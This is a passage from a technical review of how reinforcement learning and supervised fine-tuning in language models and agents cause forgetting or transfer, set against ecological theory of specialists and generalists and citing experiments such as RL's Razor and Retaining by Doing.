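In language models the evidence is less direct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. The total change in the weights had an average length of about 0.03 after RL and 7.4 after SFT. They also measured the cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.00001 between RL tasks, roughly what we would expect from random directions among so many weights. Between SFT tasks, it ranged from 0.1 to 1 in absolute value.

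They attribute part of this difference to the advantages in GRPO adding up to zero. If all eight answers to a prompt are in English, the push towards English from the good answers cancels the push away from it from the bad ones. SFT has no bad answers to cancel anything, so it reinforces whatever the examples have in common.

Unrelated directions should cause little forgetting but also little transfer. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that RL raised scores on the untrained tasks by 2.3 points on average, so comparing the final weight changes misses something. The overall direction of a training run can differ from the direction of the gradient at any single step.

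### Where a model differs from a population

In the replicator equation for reward training, the competing types are answers, while in Levins's model of habitats they are whole organisms. If some bacteria in a flask lose an ability, others that kept it may take over when conditions change. A developer usually trains only one model at a time, so if that model loses an ability, no other model can take over, although the developer can go back to a saved copy.

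Gradients also differ from mutations, because a mutation can break an unused gene even when selection doesn't favour the change, while a gradient moves a weight only if the weight affects the reward. An unused ability could therefore survive indefinitely if it relied on weights that nothing else used. So relaxed selection should matter less in AI models than in bacteria, and most lost abilities should be side effects of learning something else.

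Pretraining rewards predicting text rather than succeeding at tasks, so the model is probably still well inside its fitness set when RL begins. If so, transfer should come early, and trade-offs should appear only after longer training.

Reward training also averages differently from natural selection. Rappeport and Nitzan show that when the environment changes from one generation to the next, the type with the highest average logarithm of fitness, and so the highest geometric mean, wins in the long run. Reward training instead adds rewards up, so the wet specialist from the earlier example would beat the generalist even if the two kinds of task alternated in long stretches. Scoring zero on one task only lowers the specialist's average reward, whereas zero fitness in one generation would end its lineage. Long stretches can still cause forgetting, because while the model trains on one task,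 no gradient from the other protects what it learned before.

The most important difference may be that a prompt usually shows which task the model faces. The model can then behave like one specialist when asked for a proof and like another when asked for a translation, which is a form of plasticity. Each specialty still needs some of the network's weights, so the network's size might matter. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted examples of a task into ordinary language training. The cosine similarity between the overall gradient and the best direction for the task was 0.08 ± 0.02 in a model with 1 billion weights and 0.04 ± 0.04 in one with 300 million. The higher value would mean less interference in the larger model, but the ranges overlap.

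Cues can also cause losses. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to answer questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After RL on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Refusing questions labelled B had no effect on the reward, but it spread because it was part of the character that earned more, much as a harmful mutation can spread when it occurs in the same cell as a useful one. The model could still have answered those questions, so it lost a behaviour rather than knowledge. The researchers deliberately linked the characters to the labels, so the result doesn't show how often similar links arise in ordinary models.

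### Earlier work joining the two fields

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) used machine learning to make predictions about evolution, the reverse of the approach here. The simulated organisms were networks of genes that developed into patterns of traits. Eight target patterns combined the same few modules in different ways, and the populations evolved towards three of them in turn. The experiment tested whether the networks would also become able to produce the other five.

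The outcome depended on how fast the targets changed. When they changed every two generations, the networks settled on one compromise pattern that matched none of the three. When each target lasted 4 million generations, the networks produced only the first. When each lasted 40,000 generations, they produced all three and, less often, three new patterns from the same family. The ability to produce new patterns improved at first and then declined as the networks became better at the old ones, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Random variation in the targets delayed this decline. A penalty on each connection between genes prevented it, and the networks then produced all eight patterns.

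These results suggest that variety helps, but they also show that alternation can be too fast or too slow. In Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, types with more adjustable parameters eventually outcompeted simpler ones if the environment was complex and stable, but rapid change favoured the simpler types because the complex ones took longer to find a good fit. Neither simulation gave organisms a cue that identified the current environment, as a prompt does for a language model.

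A December 2021 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, was closer to the present question, at least in its title. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Ecological Theory of RL* (2021), called on researchers to study how the properties of tasks and environments affect what RL agents learn. But it took the word "ecological" from James Gibson's psychology, which studies perception in relation to the surroundings, and it did not mention specialists or generalists. Natural ecology was only one of the seven fields that the invited speakers covered, according to NeurIPS's *Workshop Schedule* (2021).

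*Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution* (Nisioti, Jodogne-del Litto and Moulin-Frier, 2021) applied hypotheses about human evolution to RL. Under these hypotheses, a constant environment may favour fixed, innate behaviour, and a variable one may favour organisms that adjust to what they observe. Their research group, the Flowers Team, later simulated populations in which tolerating a wider range of conditions lowered fitness in the best ones. The team's *An ecological approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that adaptability evolved when there were many niches or when conditions changed over time. The team concluded that an agent will be only as general as its history and environment require. However, the simulation assumed a trade-off between tolerance and peak fitness, which a language model that recognises its task may not face.

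### Six predictions

The predictions below concern when losses should be larger. A model may lose nothing, because training on one task also improves another when their gradients have a positive inner product. Predictions 2 and 3 follow mainly from the mathematics of gradients, and the others draw more on ecology.

1. Loss should be greater when the training environment is constant. If the tasks, rules and layout never change, a model can rely on details that hold only there, and no gradient protects the abilities it would need elsewhere. Variation in those details should make such shortcuts less rewarding.

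2. Loss should grow with the distance between the new task and what the model already does. Distance here means how far the model's probabilities have to move, which may differ from how unfamiliar the subject looks. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that the gradients of RL tasks in a language model were less well aligned between algorithmic problems and algebra than within one of these domains. But the bacteria give this prediction little support, since Leiby and Marx found no relation between the similarity of two foods and the gain or loss of growth.

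3. Loss should grow with the size of the updates. For a given direction, the first-order effect is proportional to the length of the step, and the effect near a peak is proportional to its square. On-policy RL should therefore usually cause less forgetting than SFT on examples that the model itself would rarely produce.

4. Loss should grow with the length of training. Because trade-offs may appear only late, a short run without losses is weak evidence that a long one would be safe. Losses from trade-offs should appear while the reward is still rising, and losses from drift should build up slowly.

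5. Loss should be greatest in abilities that the task leaves unused or that the environment supplies for free. An agent that always sees a complete map, for example, has no need to remember where it has been. If these abilities share weights with what the agent is learning, they may deteriorate without any effect on its reward.

6. Mixing tasks should protect abilities, at some cost in peak skill. In the example with two weights, a step on algebra alone raises the reward for algebra by 0.05 and lowers it for medicine by 0.01. A step along the average of the two gradients raises them by 0.02 and 0.005. The model then improves at both, but more slowly at algebra. If the trade-off persists at the edge of the fitness set, it will also end up worse at algebra than a specialist, however long it trains.

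## Language models trained on one task, by reward and by imitation

Researchers can test the predictions about update size and distance by training copies of one model on the same task with different methods, then checking what abilities each copy loses on other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it on mathematics problems, chemistry questions, or tool use, in which the model has to call the right software with the right inputs.

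The RL copies learned through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The SFT copies imitated worked answers from much stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting with six benchmarks unrelated to the training, which test everyday reasoning, general knowledge, common misconceptions, following exact instructions, and writing short programs.

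A method can avoid forgetting by teaching the model very little, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods at equal levels of skill on the new task. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best retention at each level. With RL, scores on the six benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with sharp losses on those benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, the losses were milder at first but grew quickly as accuracy on the new task got high. The same contrast appeared in a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

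The prediction about update size would lead us to expect this of on-policy training. But RL and SFT differ in several ways, and we can't tell from this comparison alone which difference matters.

### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one they found was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big[D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

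where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model after it, and the average runs over prompts $x$ from the new task. The original model comes first here, the opposite of the usual order in an RL penalty, so the value has no upper limit if the trained model abandons the original's answers. A developer can compute it during training without testing any of the old abilities.

The earlier algebra and geometry example shows that equally accurate models can differ in this respect. The original model solved the problem with algebra 30% of the time and with geometry 10%, and was wrong the other 60%. The last row of the table below adds a model that imitates a teacher who prefers geometry.

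| Training | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 74% | 25% | 1% | 2.1 |
| Ordinary gradient | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2.2 |
| Imitation of the teacher | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.2 |

Removing the wrong answers contributes the same amount to every row, so the differences between rows come only from which correct answers replace them. RL starts from what the model already does, while a teacher may do something else entirely.

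Testing the idea took far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task. They trained a three-layer network to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. One SFT version taught it to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used two labels for even digits and two for odd digits.

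Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the divergence, with about 500 runs per method, and found that RL and both versions of SFT fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Swapping the arguments of the divergence lowered the R² only to 0.93, so their order made little difference in this task. In the language models, the R² was 0.71, and the researchers attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

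Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Three measures of their size gave R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and some networks forgot a lot although their weights had hardly moved. Forgetting seems to depend on the distance between the models' answers, not the distance between their weights. These results qualify the prediction about update size, which holds for a fixed direction, because different training methods move the weights in different directions. In this task, steps that changed the network's answers more also tended to point more towards the weights that did worse on clothing.

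A correlation could have another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the divergence directly. For each digit, they calculated the mixture of correct labels closest to the network's original answers, which means scaling up the original probabilities of the correct labels until they add to 1. If the network gave 50% to the label 4, 25% to the label 6 and 25% to odd labels, the ideal mixture for an even digit would be 67% for 4 and 33% for 6. SFT on labels drawn from this mixture caused less forgetting than RL did, so imitation is not harmful in itself. The result also fits the replicator equation, under which equally rewarded answers keep their original odds. Ordinary gradients do not preserve those odds, which may be why RL caused slightly more forgetting.

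"RL's Razor" is the name of a theorem that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest policy that is always correct. The theorem uses a different divergence from the empirical law, because it measures closeness with the trained model as the first argument. It also assumes that updates move almost all the way to the reweighted mixture of answers, and that the possible policies have a geometry that real networks lack. Even if these assumptions held, the theorem would explain only why RL stays close. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a large shift on chemistry questions should damage a model's ability to write programs.

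### Learning from the model's own answers

RL might cause less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers, or because it also learns from wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. A version of RL that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which contrasts correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, behaved much like SFT. So the benefit came from using the model's own answers.

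Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each model on following instructions (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, mathematics, and two sets of safety questions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on MMLU through SFT but lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests. Through GRPO it gained 14.6 points on MMLU with no average loss elsewhere. Across the three training tasks and the two larger models, the average loss on the other tests ranged from 5.6 to 38.5 points with SFT and never exceeded 3.4 points with GRPO.

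Two simpler explanations for why RL caused so little forgetting failed. The first was the KL penalty in the GRPO runs, but removing it made little difference except in Llama models trained on instructions. The second was GRPO's comparison to the group average, but REINFORCE, an older RL method without that comparison, caused similarly little forgetting in most cases, though it taught the models less.

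Chen and colleagues varied the source of the SFT examples, and their results are harder to reconcile with the image task. Before training, they had each model answer every training question five times and kept only the correct answers as examples. In principle this is the ideal mixture, since discarding a model's wrong answers leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. Yet the smallest Llama model, trained this way on MMLU, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO, and diverged about ten times as far from the original model. A likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers teaches the model those particular answers rather than the mixture they came from. When the researchers had Qwen models produce new examples at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

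These experiments give the KL law only moderate support. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest losses, but the correlation between the two across all models, methods and tasks was only 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because divergences were many times larger on Countdown than on MMLU. But even within one task, a larger divergence doesn't always mean a larger loss. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 when it imitated its own answers, and 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 when it imitated a larger model. The law works well for distinguishing RL from SFT but is much less reliable for comparing different kinds of SFT.

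Chen and colleagues also simulated what happens when the new task is further from what the model already does. They represented a model's answers by two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and trained the model to move the second curve to a target. RL moved it there and left the old curve almost intact, but when they increased the distance to the target from 4 to 6 units, RL also began to damage the old curve. This agrees with the prediction that loss of old knowledge grows with distance, though the simulation is far simpler than a real language model. Neither group ran a proper test, which would train one model by RL on a series of tasks at increasing distances from its existing answers.

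### How much depends on the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argued that most of the forgetting attributed to SFT comes from poor settings. Developers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that much lower rates often gave nearly the same score, and sometimes a better one, with a fraction of the forgetting. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and added SFT runs with smaller batches and a fifth or a tenth of the original learning rate. Each cell below gives the change on the trained task and then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

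| Model and trained task | SFT, high rate | SFT, low rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The difference in forgetting between SFT and RL disappears in the larger model and mostly disappears in the smaller one, where GRPO still causes less forgetting. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because its SFT examples contained no reasoning. This lack of reasoning may also explain part of the large gap that Chen and colleagues had found on Countdown.

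This is the best evidence so far that the size of each update matters, since the runs with a low learning rate used the same examples and method as those with a high one. But the total distance the weights moved was again uninformative. Joshi and colleagues measured it in several ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot a great deal and runs that did not. Long training was not the main problem either, since severe forgetting began early in the runs with a high learning rate. However, none of the runs lasted more than three passes through the data.

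Their criticism applies less clearly to Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already tried learning rates as low as most of those Joshi and colleagues recommend and had compared only the best trade-offs. But on the same chemistry benchmark, Joshi and colleagues found an SFT run that gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 elsewhere. This disagreement is unresolved. Joshi and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights instead of 3 billion, but size is an unconvincing explanation because Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

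Careful settings did not always help. When models were trained on questions from the American bar exam, the SFT run with the best balance of gain and loss gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Joshi and colleagues compared it with self-distillation, an on-policy method without a reward, in which the model writes without seeing the worked answer and a copy of the model that can see it grades each word. Self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. When the loss was limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3. On-policy training therefore still seems to have an advantage when the model has to change a lot. Joshi and colleagues did not search for settings at which RL causes severe forgetting, so it is still unclear how much RL depends on the learning rate.

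The size of the drop also depended heavily on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required a free response, such as a program or a solution, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Much of the damage from SFT may therefore be to the model's ability to produce a usable response rather than to its underlying knowledge.

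### What changes inside the network

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that training a very simple model to imitate correct answers can make it wrong about something it already knew. The correct answer to each question is one of two meanings, and each meaning can be worded in several ways, such as "4" and "four". The teacher that the model imitates always gives the right meaning but uses certain wordings more often than others. The same rule determines the right answer in the old task and the new one, but the questions in the new task share an irrelevant feature.

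SFT teaches the model to associate the teacher's preferred wording with that feature. On a question from the old task, the feature can then raise the score of the preferred wording above that of the correct answer. RL rewards every correct wording equally. Liang and colleagues prove that if the model starts with no preference among wordings and makes no errors on the old task, exact RL updates preserve both properties, while SFT causes errors during at least part of training. The proof assumes that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. A language model also starts with preferences among wordings, so RL would change its wording.

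Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the difference in the internal activity of real models. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to their chemistry models and measured how closely each model's representation of the similarities between paragraphs matched the original model's, on a scale where 1 is identical. The RL model scored 0.94, while the SFT model, with similar accuracy in chemistry, scored 0.56.

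Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in more detail in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained two Qwen models on the same mathematics data, once by SFT and once by RL. They then used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activity of several models using one shared list of features. Each feature is a pattern that is active only some of the time. If a feature matters in the trained model but hardly at all in the original, training probably created it. SFT created many such features and suppressed many of the original ones, while RL created few. The features most specific to SFT appeared early and stayed, while those most specific to RL kept changing until near the end of training.

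Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. They found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used 297 heads, about half of its total, to answer chemistry questions. After two passes through the chemistry data, the RL model still used 72.5% of these heads and the SFT model used 59.0%. The RL model also did better on the old tasks.

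This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers studied only one model. The heads belonged to the circuit for chemistry, the subject of the training, so their survival doesn't directly explain why the model could still write programs. The researchers also describe their RL run as a continuation of the SFT model, in which case RL must have restored some heads rather than preserved them.

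They also report that the RL model forgot less than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. This is a problem for the general idea that a model forgets less when its answers stay close to the original's. It does not test the KL law, because the law concerns divergence on prompts from the new task, and they describe measuring it on prompts from the old tasks.

### Gains on other subjects

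Reward training on one subject can also improve a model's performance on others. Shi and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on five sets of questions about science, medicine and common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last row averages the three sets not listed separately.

| Test | 4B before | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B before | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
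| MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Three other sets | 30.4 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 37.1 |

The smaller model's rise from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA is the most striking result but probably the least informative. Each question has five options, so the smaller model started at chance level, while the larger one already scored 77.6%. It seems more likely that the smaller model initially had trouble with the question format than that it learned common sense from mathematics problems. The larger model's fall to 30.1% after SFT may also be a format problem. Transfer to the three other sets was more modest, with both RL models gaining about 2.5 points, close to the average gain of 2.3 points that Zhu and colleagues found when they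 trained a smaller model on single subjects.

Shi and colleagues then asked which internal changes were responsible. They collected the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right, and picked out the features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in all five sets. There were 50 such features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching them off in the RL models made between 14% and 46% of these answers wrong again, depending on the model and the set. Raising their activity in the original models corrected between 12.5% and 56%, without further training. The original models must therefore have had much of the knowledge they needed. These tests covered only questions on which RL had helped, so they don't show how many other answers the same intervention would have made wrong.

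*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) had already reported the contrast between the methods. Huan and colleagues surveyed more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using RL for one version and SFT for another. The RL version generalised well to other fields, while the SFT version often lost general abilities. They linked these losses to larger shifts in the SFT models' outputs and internal representations.

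Transfer also depends on the target subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues assembled about 92,000 problems from six domains and trained models on different selections of them. Mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the RL used problems from other domains. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables did not improve much until models trained on those kinds of problems. Cheng and colleagues relate this to pretraining, where the first group of subjects is far more common. This agrees with the feature experiment, since training in other domains can bring out an ability only if the model already has it. A gain on science questions after mathematics training is therefore weak evidence of transfer to subjects that pretraining hardly covered.

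### Answers lost and won behind a stable average

All the results so far are average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. If a model forgets ten facts and learns ten others, its score stays the same, but a user who needed one of the forgotten facts is worse off. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models question by question. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong as forgetting, and those that changed from wrong to right as backward transfer.

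Lucky guesses complicate the count. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the questions before training and $a'$ afterwards, and each question has $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

The fraction is the estimated share of lucky correct answers before training. Suppose a model scores 70 out of 100 on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12 answers change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The estimated number of right-to-wrong changes due to chance is 0.1 × 0.3 of the 100 questions, or 3, which leaves 9 cases of forgetting and, by the same reasoning, 9 of transfer.

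This correction is probably too small. A model is likely to be guessing on the same difficult questions before and after training, but the correction treats a lucky guess before training as unrelated to a wrong answer on the same question afterwards. In the example, the model would know 60 answers and guess the other 40, getting about 10 of them right by luck. On the second attempt it would miss 7 or 8 of those 10, so 4 or 5 cases of "forgetting" would remain after the correction even if its knowledge had not changed. Small figures on this measure are therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

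Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 pairs of models, each pair taken before and after some stage of training, on 12 benchmarks. They call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate up to 20%, and high above that. They did not separate RL from SFT, because the two looked similar on this measure. That doesn't fit well with the controlled experiments, but the finished models also differed in their data and starting points, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference between the methods.

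Three of the models had gone through substantial RL, and they had little in common:

- QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, belonged to a group of models that made large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting in this group was generally low, but it was moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture.
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained with GRPO to specialise in mathematics, forgot substantially in many categories. When Harmon and colleagues read its answers, they found that it often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages.
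- Intellect-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained by RL on computers in many locations, showed almost no forgetting or transfer. It had also gained almost nothing on the mathematics tests that its training was meant to improve, so Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training had barely changed it.

The losses in QwQ-32B's group roughly fit the prediction about unused abilities, since solving equations doesn't require remembering facts about culture. But models that had only learned to follow instructions also had their largest losses in culture and general knowledge, so narrow reasoning training can't fully explain the pattern. Part of the gain in mathematics may be superficial. The models in this group started as base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from learning to do so.

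Some of the apparent losses also come from failures to follow instructions. OpenCodeReasoner, a family of models trained by SFT on programming alone, showed consistently high forgetting. When given multiple-choice questions whose options were numbers, some of these models replied with the number instead of the letter. Related programming models embedded their answers in Python code. To allow for this, Harmon and colleagues had a second language model read the responses. They caution that when a right answer becomes wrong, the model may only have stopped giving it in the expected way.

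## Agents trained in one environment and tested in four others

Most of the models in the previous experiments answered one question at a time. An agent instead acts, reads the result and acts again, and every environment has its own commands and rules. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how much of what an agent learns by RL in one environment carries over to others. They used five environments, all in text:

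- WebShop, an online shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, a set of questions that the agent answers with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, in which it crafts items from the game Minecraft
- ALFWorld, a simulated home with tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin
- BabyAI, a grid world in which it walks to objects, picks them up and goes through doors

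The researchers used GRPO to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in each of five environments. They then tested every copy in all five. The table gives the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each task, with each copy's score in its training environment in bold.

| Trained on | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world | Average change elsewhere |
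|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| Shopping | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| Search | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

The agents gained 15 to 65 points in the environment they were trained in, and they also improved there on tasks of a different difficulty. When the 7B model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. In the other environments, the average gain was only 3.4 points, although 15 of the 20 scores rose.

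Much of that small average comes from the grid world, where agents trained in the other four environments gained an average of 10.6 points. The remaining 16 scores rose by an average of 1.7 points. Search scores did not improve overall, and household scores fell slightly. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the strict rules and sparse feedback in these two environments. The household environment returns only "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

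The largest transfer was from search to shopping, plausibly because the model trained on search had learned to look for the key details. In an example that Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products.

### The same design in ecology

Ecologists use this design in reciprocal transplants, where they grow plants from two sites at both sites and check whether the local plants do better. Leimu and Fischer (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis of Local Adaptation in Plants*, collected 1,032 such comparisons from 35 studies. Local plants did better at 71% of the sites, but at both sites in only 45% of pairs. By contrast, the agent trained in each environment had the highest score there at both model sizes, so the local agent did better in both environments in all ten pairs.

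Comparing each agent's score in its training environment with its own scores in the other four would be a mistake. *Trophic generalism in the winter moth* warns that this kind of comparison is misleading when one habitat is easier than another. The search agent scored 46.1 in its training environment and 80.3 in the grid world, but only because the grid world is easier, as the untrained model's scores show.

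Agents can also have a local advantage without getting worse elsewhere. Most of these agents did better than the untrained model even in environments they weren't trained in, though they improved less than the agents trained there. Similarly, the mites raised on wheat improved on barley, but less than those raised on barley.

This may depend on the starting point, because another team used almost the same design and found mostly losses. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one environment at a time, either shopping, household tasks, a simulated science laboratory, or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the runs that covered all four environments, all 12 scores in environments the model hadn't been trained in fell, by 4.4 points on average.

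Before these runs, the team had given the model supervised examples from every environment except Sokoban, because it could hardly do the science tasks, so it had some practised skills to lose. Xi and colleagues started with untrained models, which may still have had general habits to learn, such as writing a valid command. In the terms of Levins's model, they were probably further inside the fitness set. The supervised examples also made the model's skill at Sokoban easier to lose. After RL on shopping or household tasks, its Sokoban score fell by about a third with the examples but did not fall without them.

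### Why grid-world training hurt shopping

The largest loss in the table is in shopping, where grid-world training cut the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of valid actions that only their grid world provides at every step. They argue that the agent comes to depend on this list and gets worse at planning many steps ahead, so it struggles to choose valid actions when there is no list.

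Bacteria can similarly lose the ability to make something that their habitat supplies. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, kept eight populations of *E. coli* in a medium that contained all 20 of the amino acids that proteins are built from. After 2,000 generations, six of the populations contained mutants that could no longer make some of these amino acids, ten on average. The mutants outcompeted their ancestor when the medium supplied amino acids but lost to it when the supply stopped.

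The comparison is imperfect because natural selection favoured the loss in these bacteria, probably because making amino acids takes energy, so this was not a case of relaxed selection. The reward in the grid world does not obviously favour an agent that has lost the ability to work out valid actions, since an agent that keeps this ability can use the list just as well. If the ability declined, the decline was probably a side effect.

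Agents can certainly learn to use such a list. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, studied a version of the household environment that supplies one at every step. They wrote a simple script that read only the list, and it solved all 134 games in the test, because an action such as taking a bowl appears on the list only where there is a bowl. They then interfered with the input to a 7B agent that other researchers had trained by RL:

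| Input to the agent | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8% |
| Observations blank | 74.6% |
| False entries added to the list | 83.6% |
| Both changes | 23.9% |

The agent could therefore do fairly well with either source. Chen and Chen also edited one source at a time and measured how far the agent's next action followed the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL had raised the response to the list from 0.12 to 0.25 and the response to the observations from 0.23 to 0.50, so this agent had not switched from observing its surroundings to reading the list. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the same RL method raised the response to the list (from 0.14 to 0.44) much more than the response to the observations (from 0.11 to 0.24).

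Dependence on the list does not easily explain several of Xi and colleagues' own results. Crafting and household tasks have no list either, yet the 7B agent trained in the grid world did slightly better on both than the untrained model. The 3B agent trained in the grid world improved at shopping, from 15.3 to 28.4, but got worse at household tasks.

Agents that trained in a second environment after the grid world provide the best evidence against a simple version of the account. One scored 92.5 on household tasks and another scored 86.0 on crafting, so both had learned to act without a list. But they still scored only 13.6 and 18.0 on shopping. An agent that trained on search after the grid world scored 33.7 on shopping, above the untrained model. The grid world may therefore have damaged something more specific to shopping, such as writing a good query or reading a long page of results.

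Another possible explanation is that the grid world teaches agents to think less before they act. After training on its easier tasks, the 3B model finished in about 4 turns instead of 11 and wrote 161 tokens per attempt instead of 625. Liu, Guan and colleagues found that written reasoning during RL helped their agents retain abilities in other environments. But the 3B model is the one that improved at shopping, so brevity alone can't be the explanation.

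Researchers could test the list account directly by training two copies in the grid world, one with the full list at every step and the other with only fixed examples of the command format, and keeping everything else the same. Liu and Sjoqvist used this design in a final report for a Stanford course. They measured transfer on household tasks, but a test of this loss would have to include shopping. The account would gain strong support if the copy trained without the list stayed near 28.6 on shopping while the other fell to about 10. It would gain more if a list of valid actions in the shop then restored the score of the copy trained with the list.

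A test that removes the list also needs the untrained model as a control. The list also shows a model how to word its commands, so a model can fail without it even if training has not made it dependent on the list. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.5% of household tasks with a list and 0.02% without one.

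### One environment after another

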